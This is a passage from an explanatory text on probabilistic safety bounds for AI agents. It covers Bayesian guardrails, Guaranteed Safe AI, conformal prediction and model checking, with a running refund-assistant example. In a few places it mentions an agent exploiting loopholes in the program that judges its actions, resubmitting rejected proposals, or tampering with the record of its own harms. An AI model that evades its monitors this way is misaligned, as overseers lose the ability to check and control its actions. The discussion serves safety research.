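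The expert can add a question about who owns the order, but each new question may double the number of states and spread the recorded runs more thinly over them. Some risks also depend on the history of a task, such as a card change twenty steps earlier, which the present state records only if one of the questions covers it. The chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, so it no longer matches the agent once a warning in the prompt changes what the agent does next. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers errors from having too few runs but not errors from badly chosen states.

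## Bounds that depend on a model of the world

ProbGuard's Markov chain predicts whether an agent will reach a state that an expert has marked as unsafe. Often the expert cannot mark the states without knowing what an action will cause. Suppose version A of the refund assistant proposes to refund a jacket to a card that first appeared in the customer's account yesterday. The payment is correct if the customer added the card and a harm event if an impostor did. Even if the shop could calculate the exact probability that the model proposes this payment, it still might not know how likely the payment is to cause harm.

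That second probability depends on the possible outcomes of the action:

P(harm | situation, action) = Σ P(outcome | situation, action) × P(harm | outcome)

The first factor requires a world model, and the second requires a specification of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. A program can check the rule "the refund equals the recorded price" by comparing the output with a record, but to check "no money goes to an impostor", it has to predict something about the world.

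### Specification, world model and verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI is the name that Dalrymple and colleagues give to a family of designs with three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system itself can remain impossible to interpret, because the guarantee concerns what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

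| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of what people might want in every context |
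| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The difficulty of building a world model varies greatly between tasks. If a language model translates a program between programming languages, the specification requires both programs to behave alike, and the world model only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a far more detailed world model, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and under what circumstances. A property that holds in every possible world needs no world model.

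The word "guaranteed" covers several kinds of result. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier near the top of their scale. But their definition also allows an estimate that approaches a correct upper bound as computing power grows, even though it may be too low at any given moment.

Errors in the world model add up over time, as an agent's own errors do. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system proven safe over n steps using a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound can be far below 1 over a long task, even though the proof is correct. A world model therefore has to be about as reliable as the safety bound it supports.

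### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas with a programme that now has £59m. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write a mathematical model of one application, such as balancing an electricity grid, and state the safety criteria. Other models would search for proofs that a controller keeps the probability of failure below a bound, and a formally verified program would check the proofs. The programme divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. In the machine-learning part, researchers were to train a controller that had a verified probability bound and outperformed controllers without one on a complex simulated system.

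That part never went ahead because ARIA stopped selecting a team for it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the required capabilities would arrive without the programme. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been successful. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, though the first projects in that area continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

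Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the current plan in May 2026. The £18m for machine learning has gone to tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These reasons don't imply that the original bounds are impossible, but ARIA also cancelled the experiment that would have provided the best evidence that they are feasible. Software is easier to start with because its behaviour depends less on unknown facts about the world. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

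### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Several world models may fit the same data and still disagree about the next action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound for this case. They call each candidate model a theory. A theory assigns a probability to every possible series of observations, and also a probability of harm to every proposed action. Their guardrail works as follows:

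1. Give each theory a starting weight, its prior probability.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. When the agent proposes an action, set aside the theories with too little weight.
4. Take the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories, and block the action if it exceeds a threshold.

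For the jacket, suppose the shop has three theories. In the ordinary theory, nearly all customers who add a card are genuine. In the mix-up theory, the database sometimes merges two customers with the same name. In the fraud theory, a gang has begun to take over accounts and collect refunds. After the data so far, the weights are:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
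| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Mix-up | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Fraud | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0200 |

The products add up to 0.0232, the average probability of harm. A guardrail that used this average with a 5% threshold would allow the payment. If the fraud theory is true, however, 40% of such payments go to criminals. The cautious bound is 0.4 with the fraud theory included and 0.01 without it, so the rule for setting theories aside determines whether a guardrail using that bound would allow the payment.

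The average, 2.32%, is the correct probability if the weights are right, meaning that theories with a weight of 5% turn out to be true 5% of the time. In that case, a shop that always used 40% would refuse many harmless refunds. But the starting weights are somebody's judgment, so Bengio and colleagues want a bound that holds whichever theory is true, as long as the true one started with a weight above zero.

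### Two theorems and their conditions

The first theorem assumes independent observations from a distribution that never changes. The list of theories must be finite or countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), no two theories may describe the same distribution, and the true theory must be on the list with a starting weight above zero. The bound comes from the theory with the largest product of current weight and predicted probability of harm. With probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory predicts.

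The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory eventually outweighs every other. Write w and h for the true theory's weight and probability of harm, and w′ and h′ for those of the chosen theory. Then

w × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w × h

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the second because the chosen theory has the largest product. Dividing by w gives h′ ≥ h. In the example, this rule selects the fraud theory and gives a bound of 0.4. The theorem does not give the value of N, so the shop could not tell whether it had collected enough data for the bound to apply.

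The general theorem drops the assumption of independence and has no waiting period. Observations may depend on each other and on the agent's earlier actions, and the distribution may change over time, provided the true theory describes the change. The rule for keeping theories uses a number α between 0 and 1. Sort the theories by weight, and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories above it. The highest probability of harm among the kept theories is the bound. If

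α < δ × (starting weight of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is correct for every action at every point in time.

Evidence rarely lowers the weight a Bayesian gives the true theory by very much. Bengio and colleagues consider W, 1 divided by the true theory's current weight, and show that the expected value of W never rises. Suppose two theories start with a weight of one half each, so W = 2. The true theory gives a certain observation a probability of 0.5, and its rival gives it 0.8. If the observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to 0.385 and W rises to 2.6. If it does not, the weight rises to 0.714 and W falls to 1.4. Under the true theory both cases are equally likely, so the expected value of W is still 2.

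Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to any quantity that is never negative and whose expected value never rises. The probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. For example, a gambler in a fair game who starts with one pound and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding twenty. The running score of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which has to reach 20 for 95% confidence, relies on the same inequality. Applied to W, it means that the probability of the true theory's weight ever falling below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that starting value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays among those kept, and the maximum over the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm.

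Whether the shop keeps the fraud theory depends on its choice of α. Suppose all three theories started with a weight of one third. With α = 0.1, the fraud theory drops out because 0.05 is less than 0.1, and the bound is 0.01, but the theorem guarantees a correct bound with a probability of only 70%. With α = 0.01, the fraud theory stays in, the bound is 0.4 and the guarantee rises to 97%. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that needs no list of kept theories and instead divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's starting weight. For δ = 0.05, this version gives a bound of 1.2 in this example, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

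The theorem's bound may fail with probability δ, so the probability that the next action passes the guardrail and does harm is at most the guardrail's threshold plus δ. For the shop's target of 10⁻⁷ per message, δ must be below 10⁻⁷ and α below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Any theory with more weight than α can block a payment.

Data can reduce a theory's weight quickly if the theory makes distinctive predictions. The fraud theory implies that 40% of these refunds are wrong. If employees investigated about thirty of them and found all of them genuine, the theory's weight would fall from 0.05 to below 3 × 10⁻⁸. If a theory with the same initial weight implied one wrongful refund in a million, and its rivals implied none, it would take about 14 million clean cases to remove it. A Bayesian bound can therefore make good use of evidence about mechanisms that would cause frequent harm, but it is still subject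 to the limits of testing when the harm is rare under every plausible theory.

Some theories make identical predictions about the data and differ only in the harm they predict. If an impostor's card matches the account, the shop's records will show a correct payment. The theory that the records capture every harm therefore gains or loses weight together with the theory that they miss some impostors, however long the shop waits. Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem for a system that might tamper with the record of its own harms. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. It can therefore block the action that would cause the failure, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

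These bounds can be overcautious, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this overcaution among their open questions, and mention a human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour as one possibility.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten levers on a machine. Each lever has ten features, each recorded as zero or one, and a hidden list of the same length determines which features add to the lever's average reward. The actual reward varies randomly around that average. If it exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The game lasts at most 25 rounds. The agent prefers levers with high expected rewards, which are also more likely to cause an explosion.

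Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory with a starting weight of 1/1,024, and the computer can update all the weights exactly. The experiment included 10,000 games for each of several guardrails, including one that used the average over all theories and one that used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know.

With α close to 0, the guardrail from the general theorem rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail from the theorem for independent data was about as conservative as the general one with a low α, although the data in the game were not independent. Even the cheating guardrail often failed when it allowed actions with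 a 10% probability of harm, since 25 such actions lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00005. In a separate run without a guardrail, the bound for larger values of α was correct much more often than the theorem guarantees, but these successes came mainly from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. A guardrail needs to be right about these actions, so the bound's overall success rate is a poor measure of safety.

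The experiment could not test the most demanding condition of the theorems, because the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates.

### If the true theory is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026) mainly criticizes this condition. It accepts the theorems but argues that they are circular as a basis for safety in open-ended use. Knowing that the list contains the true theory would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible. Anyone who could do that would already have solved most of the problem the bound was meant to solve. The paper also argues that if the condition fails, the theorems give no weaker guarantee.

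The last point is correct, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of how the weights can go wrong. Suppose that exactly half of a certain kind of refund request is fraudulent, but the list contains only the theories "40%" and "60%", with equal starting weights. Each honest request multiplies the odds in favour of "40%" by 1.5, and each fraudulent one divides them by 1.5, so the odds rise and fall forever. Whenever honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by twelve, the odds are about 130 to 1. With α = 0.01, the guardrail then discards "60%" and reports a bound of 40%, although the true figure is 50%. This will keep happening however much data the shop collects.

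The error here is modest, and the shop could reduce it by adding theories for 41%, 42% and so on. Leaving out a whole mechanism is much worse. If nobody thinks of the gang that takes over accounts, the list contains only the ordinary and mix-up theories, and the bound is 0.01 when the true value is 0.4. Adding more theories between those two would not correct the bound.

The argument from Ville's inequality also works if the list lacks the true theory but contains one that predicts the same observations and at least as much harm. The shop therefore doesn't need to know exactly how harmful an outcome is, as long as it doesn't underestimate the harm. But some theory on the list still has to predict the observations correctly, and for version A these include what customers write and what the agent's tools return.

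Whether the argument is circular depends on how much the theories have to explain. An engineer who knows the physics of a valve can often justify a list of its failure modes without first proving that the whole plant is safe. The critique's charge of circularity is limited to open-ended domains, where it is persuasive. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like those people use to think through what might go wrong before a risky decision, but they have not yet proved such a bound.

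### Can anyone verify safety in an open world?

A related dispute concerns Guaranteed Safe AI as a whole. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like the complete sets of symbolic rules that a proof about the real world would need. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world. In his example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but this proved nothing about the landing and did not rule out a defective transistor in the computer. He expects proofs about the physical world to cover short periods at best. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the proposed proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in biology.

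Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be imprecise and still support a correct bound. For example, a model can correctly specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for much that cannot. When even the probabilities are unknown, the model can list the possibilities without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. This also reduces the need for exact data about the present.

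The reply answers the objection that every model is inaccurate, but it leaves open whether a model can be cautious enough to be correct and still precise enough to be useful. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that such a model is feasible "risible", and another asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under every behaviour in the set.

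The refund assistant shows when this works. If the world model allows customers to write any message, the verifier for version A would have to prove that no message leads the agent to make a wrongful payment. If even one message does, the worst-case probability of harm is 1. Version B's program pays at most once per order and only to the original card, whatever the customer writes, so the same world model supports a limit on total loss that doesn't depend on customer psychology. But the shop can't use this model to prove that customers deserve their refunds, because the model also allows them to lie about whether a jacket was defective.

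Ammann answers that a guarantee for a short period can be enough if the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next period. In one such design, a simple backup controller takes over when necessary, so the verifier only has to show that the advanced controller will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. This suits an aircraft or a power grid better than a shop, because a backup can steer an aircraft back to a safe altitude but cannot recall money that an impostor has already withdrawn.

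Ammann also wants a monitor that compares observations with the world model's predictions and hands control to a more conservative program if the two don't match. This would be useful even if the guarantee were real, because a guarantee holds only under its assumptions and a monitor can detect some of the cases in which they fail. The commenter who called useful overapproximations "risible" likes monitors but thinks a real guarantee would make them pointless. The remaining risk is the probability that an assumption fails and the monitor does not detect the failure before harm occurs. For the gang of impostors, the monitor would probably detect it only after customers began to complain.

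### When a language model writes the theories

People cannot write a world model by hand for every application, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models do much of the writing. A language model could write each theory as a probabilistic program, which is code that generates possible events with stated probabilities. Experts could read and audit this code, which they cannot do with the parameters of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that making accurate predictions will be one of the main difficulties.

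If a language model supplies a proof, a small, trusted program can check it step by step, so the proof's origin doesn't matter. No program can check a premise about the world in this way, such as the premise that fraud gangs behave as a theory describes. Ammann observes in the 2026 plan that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann considers it an open question how much AI systems can help, since that depends on how reliable they are.

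If a language model supplies the list of theories, it may omit the true one, with some probability m. The bound on the probability that an action passes the guardrail and does harm then rises from the threshold plus δ to the threshold plus δ plus m. The shop could estimate m from past incidents by giving the language model only what employees knew before each one and checking whether its list included the actual cause. By the zero-failure rule, showing that m is at most 1% would take about 300 incidents without an omission. The language model may have been trained on accounts of similar incidents, in which case the test would overstate how well it anticipates new ones.

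The theorems also require the shop to fix the theories and their starting weights before it sees the data. A language model that reads last year's mail before writing theories could produce one that predicts exactly those messages with certainty. That theory would gain almost all the weight at once, and the true theory could drop out far more often than Ville's inequality allows. To prevent this, the shop could fix a rule for starting weights in advance, such as one that gives longer programs less weight, and apply it to every theory the language model later proposes.

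Calculating the weights exactly is impossible for realistic theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them. If the shop knew that no estimate was too low by more than a factor of ten, it could keep every theory whose estimated weight is at least α/10, and the guarantee would still hold. But nobody has such a limit for a neural network, and if the network gives the true theory a weight of zero, no choice of α will include it. Bengio points out that the estimates can approach the correct weights as computing power increases, even with limited data. That would be welcome, since more computing power usually makes AI systems more capable and more dangerous, but it doesn't show how far off the estimates are today.

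A language model could also estimate the probability of harm directly. The shop could use a few hundred past cases to check whether about one in ten payments with an estimate of 10% were wrongful. But checking an estimate of 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million cases, the amount of testing the world model was supposed to avoid.

Finally, the agent may find the estimator's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the program that judges its actions. Even without such learning, an agent that can submit variants of a rejected proposal has more chances to get a harmful one accepted, like a customer who keeps resending a message. The shop can limit the number of attempts. It can also limit what the agent can propose, which leaves fewer consequences for any world model to predict.

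## Letting the model choose only from a short list

Version B of the refund assistant limits the model's proposals to three labels: "refund", "no refund" and "person". Because the list is short, the shop can work out in advance what the program will do with each label. It can also count how often the model picks the wrong label and record the counts in an error table, or confusion matrix, with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the model returned.

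### What version B can lose

Suppose that the shop adds some limits to the program. When the model returns "refund", the program pays only if the order exists, is within the return period, cost at most £50 and has had no refund yet. It also pays out at most £1,000 a day and sends any further claims to an employee. The most it can pay in a year is therefore

365 × £1,000 = £365,000

The shop can know this without testing the model. If the program's code is correct, the program will stop at the same total even if the model labels every message "refund".

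A test can support a lower figure. Suppose an employee checks the model's labels for 3,000 representative messages and finds none wrong. By the zero-failure rule, the error rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the shop can expect at most 1,000 wrong labels among a year's 1,000,000 messages. If all of them led to payments, the shop would lose at most £50,000.

Only the £365,000 figure still holds under distribution shift. If customers start using a phrase that always produces the label "refund", the program still pays out no more than £1,000 a day. If the shop's owner is 90% sure that the £50,000 figure holds, the expected loss is at most 0.9 × £50,000 + 0.1 × £365,000 = £81,500. Without the daily limit, a million payments of £50 would cost £50 million, and the same 10% doubt would contribute £5 million to the bound on expected loss.

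Neither figure comes near the earlier target of one harmful payment in ten years. A thousand a year is ten thousand times as many. Version B limits the cost of wrong payments, and a shop that can survive losing £365,000 may not need a probability of 10⁻⁷.

The daily limit also affects honest customers. It covers only twenty refunds of £50, while the shop receives about 2,700 messages a day, so on busy days many valid claims will wait for an employee. An attacker who uses up the limit every morning makes everyone else wait. Lowering the limit to £300 would reduce the largest possible yearly loss to £109,500 but lengthen the queue.

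The model writes no replies, so it cannot send a customer a false promise or another customer's address. The program fixes the card and the amount, so an impostor who adds a new card to someone's account gains nothing, and the shop no longer needs a theory of how gangs take over accounts. The shop can still pay a customer who lies about a defect or refuse one who deserves a refund. The test covers both errors, because the limit of 1,000 applies to all wrong labels together.

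Separate bounds for each row show which changes in the mail the test result can withstand. Suppose the 3,000 test messages divide as follows:

| Correct label | Test messages | Wrong labels | Upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| No refund | 2,100 | 0 | 0.14% |
| Person | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If half of next year's mail is "no refund" cases and half is "person" cases, the shop can recalculate the bound from these rows. It rises to 0.57%, or 5,700 wrong payments. Each row's bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in both falls to about 90%. The recalculated bound doesn't cover changes within a row, such as undeserving customers learning to write more persuasively.

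### Acting only when one label remains

In version B, the program acts on whatever label the model returns, even if another label was almost as likely. It could instead consider the probabilities of all three labels and ask an employee when more than one is plausible. Conformal prediction provides a rule for deciding which labels are plausible:

1. Collect N past messages and have an employee determine the correct label for each. These are the calibration cases.
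2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the model found the correct label unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and let q̂ be the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new message, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

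With 999 calibration cases and ε = 5%, q̂ is the 950th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80. The program then keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives "refund" 0.70, "person" 0.25 and "no refund" 0.05, two labels remain and the message goes to an employee. If it gives "refund" 0.93, one label remains and the program acts on it.

The method guarantees that the labels kept include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. If the new message comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among all the scores. There is therefore a 95% probability that it is no higher than the 950th calibration score, in which case the program keeps the correct label. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but if they are poor, q̂ rises and the program keeps more labels.

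This guarantee holds on average across messages. If 10% of the mail concerns damaged goods, the program might drop the correct label in half of those cases and in no others, and still meet the 95% guarantee. It also doesn't ensure that 95% of the automatic decisions are correct. If only 20% of messages are left with a single label, all the errors could fall among them, and up to a quarter of the automatic decisions could be wrong.

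The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that performs worse on all future messages. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a stricter ε. With 400 calibration cases, the shop would have to calibrate for an error rate of about 11% to be 99% confident that the true rate is at most 15%.

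The method is still impractical for very small error rates. If ε is below 1/(N + 1), the position in step 3 is higher than N, and the program has to keep every label. An error rate of 10⁻⁷ therefore requires about ten million calibration cases. The zero-failure rule requires three times as many, but only because it gives 95% confidence, while the conformal guarantee is an average.

The shop can also apply the method to money. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which bounds an expected loss instead of an error rate. The loss needs a maximum, and it must never increase as the rule becomes stricter. Here the loss is up to £50 for a wrong payment, and the rule is the minimum probability of "refund" at which the program pays. The shop chooses the lowest minimum for which

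(total loss on the calibration cases + £50) / (N + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next message is then at most α. With 3,000 calibration cases, α cannot be lower than about 1.7 pence, or £17,000 a year.

### A robot that asks for help

Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which bowl the person means. In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. If only one letter passes the conformal threshold, the robot acts. Otherwise it shows a person the options that passed.

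Turning the plan into a multiple-choice question reduces the model's decision to a single token. Ren and colleagues found that the probability of a whole written-out action was a poor score, partly because it depends on the action's length.

They tested KnowNo on real robots in two settings. In the first, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, in several steps. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen carried out a single instruction, such as throwing away the rotten item. The comparison method adds options in order of probability until their total passes a threshold, which the researchers tuned to produce the same share of correct plans in simulation:

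| Setting | Method | Correct plan | Completed task | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

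The kitchen robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action, that the text given to the model correctly describes the objects present, and that the person helping the robot always chooses correctly. Much of the success comes from that person's help, which the food-sorting robot requested at least once in 92% of trials. The experiments permitted error rates of 15% and 25%. The food experiment had 50 trials per method, so its 76% result has a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 87%.

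KnowNo also reached the target with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, in a test without robots, even though that model had a bias towards the letters D and E. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo requested human help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% with the main model, Google's PaLM 2.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. They score each task by the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct action in any step, and they apply the resulting threshold to every step. A new task's score passes this threshold with probability 1 − ε. When it does, the probabilities of the correct actions in the other steps pass too, so the correct action is among the options in every step. A union bound would instead have to divide ε among the steps.

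The method also handles the problem that an agent's earlier actions determine its later inputs. In the calibration tasks, each step follows correct earlier actions. In use, a person picks the correct action whenever several remain, so the robot stays on the same path until the first step in which the correct action is missing. The task already counts as failed at that step, so what happens afterwards does not affect the guarantee. But the more steps a task has, the lower its lowest probability tends to be, and the more often the robot has to ask. Labelling 400 tasks with several steps took about four hours.

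Later systems change what the list contains or how the model learns to choose from it. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the worst-step score and trains the model for conformal planning to reduce requests for help. *SafePath* (2025) has one language model propose paths for a vehicle and another choose among them. Its set contains at least one safe path with probability 1 − α, provided the proposals include one. The set may also contain unsafe paths, so the guarantee does not extend to the path the vehicle takes. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses the set to remove answers from a multiple-choice question, then asks the model again. If two of four answers remain, the guarantee covers the pair but not the model's final choice between them.

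The closest successor to version B is Conformal Cascade, a 2026 method by Dou and colleagues that sends a question to another model unless a single answer remains. In the shop, the program would send the message to an employee. It should also do so if no label passes the threshold, which can happen when the model spreads its probability evenly.

### Putting the error table into a model of the system

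An error table describes a single decision, but that decision's effect on the whole system depends on what happens next. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate this effect. It takes a Markov chain, like the one in ProbGuard, and computes the probability of reaching a given state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used a model checker called PRISM to analyse an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

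A neural network in this system looks at camera images and estimates the aircraft's position and heading. Nobody can write down a formula for every possible image, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with error tables based on 11,108 test images. This is the table for the heading:

| Actual heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
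|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Each row gives a set of probabilities. When the aircraft was heading right, for example, the network reported left in 211 of 1,972 images, or 10.7%. Ordinary code steers the aircraft, so the researchers could describe that code exactly. They used a simple model of the aircraft's movement.

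Suppose the aircraft in the combined chain starts on the centre line, heading straight. There is a probability of about 27% that wrong estimates lead the controller to turn right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, the probability is about 3.7% that new wrong estimates lead the controller to turn right again, which exceeds the permitted angle. This two-step path therefore has a probability of about 1%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

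The table's probabilities are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. The intervals also leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. The network never reported right in the 2,101 images where the aircraft was heading left, but an error rate of up to 0.14% would be compatible with that result. These omitted errors may be the ones that matter for a bound on a rare accident.

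Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a check that rejects images on which the network seems likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network's accuracy on the heading rose from 70% to 76%. If the check fails, the system takes another image, and after ten failures in a row it gives up. If failures were independent, it would give up about three times in a hundred million. But in fog, ten images in a row may fail for the same reason, and the network's errors may persist too. The researchers assume that the inputs always come from the same distribution and that the test images represent it.

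Researchers have since tried to relax these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table for each environmental condition, so that averaging across conditions does not hide errors in fog. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a test of whether the guarantee still holds in the setting where the system will operate.

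No published study seems to have done the same with a language model's error table. The closest work applies PRISM to the text a model generates. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build a Markov chain from token probabilities and compute a guaranteed interval for the probability that an output has a given property. One of their models plans manufacturing steps and had a test accuracy of 100%. They still measured the probability of other plans, which appear only when the program samples tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also translates a model's possible outputs into a chain for PRISM. Neither chain includes what a surrounding program does with the text.

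For version B, such a chain would be small. Suppose that a customer deserves no refund, that the model labels each of his messages "refund" with probability 0.1% and "no refund" with probability 94.9%, and that he writes again after 30% of refusals. The probability h that he eventually gets the money satisfies

h = 0.001 + 0.949 × 0.3 × h

which gives h ≈ 0.14%. A second message may be more persuasive than the first, so the shop should measure its error rate separately.

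### Bounds that need no trust in the chooser

All the methods so far measure how well the model chooses. There are also bounds that hold however badly it chooses, as long as the options come from a source with a known rate of harm. Suppose that the shop wants to send personal replies after all. A small model, trained on employees' letters, drafts N replies to each message, and a more capable model selects one. Let p be the probability that a single draft is harmful. The selected reply can be harmful only if at least one draft is, so for independent drafts

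P(harm) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

If one draft in 100,000 is harmful and the chooser sees 20, at most one reply in 5,000 is harmful, even if the chooser always picks the worst draft. In general, if each of N drafts is harmful with probability p, the reply is harmful with probability at most Np. This is a union bound, so it holds even if the drafts are not independent.

The shop still needs about 300,000 clean drafts to establish a p of one in 100,000. But it can keep the small model unchanged for years and replace the chooser whenever a better one appears, without repeating the test. Because p depends on the customers' messages, distribution shift can still make the established value too low. N must count every draft, including those the chooser rejected before asking for more.

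The worst case is realistic when N is large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* showed that a model may answer a request safely once but still give a harmful answer somewhere in 10,000 samples. A chooser that favoured harmful answers could select that one.

Developers often use a scoring model as the chooser and take the answer with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Scoring models make mistakes, and a larger N increases the chance of picking an answer whose score is wrongly high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reduces this problem by lowering the scores of answers the scoring model is uncertain about. The bound of Np holds with or without this correction.

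Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a related design called a quantilizer. It starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks them by expected usefulness. A q-quantilizer then takes a random action from the top share q of the baseline, for example the best 10%, whereas a maximizer would take the top action.

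Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the key property. If the baseline gives an action a the probability D(a), the quantilizer gives it a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q, because it only removes the lower-ranked actions and rescales the rest. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

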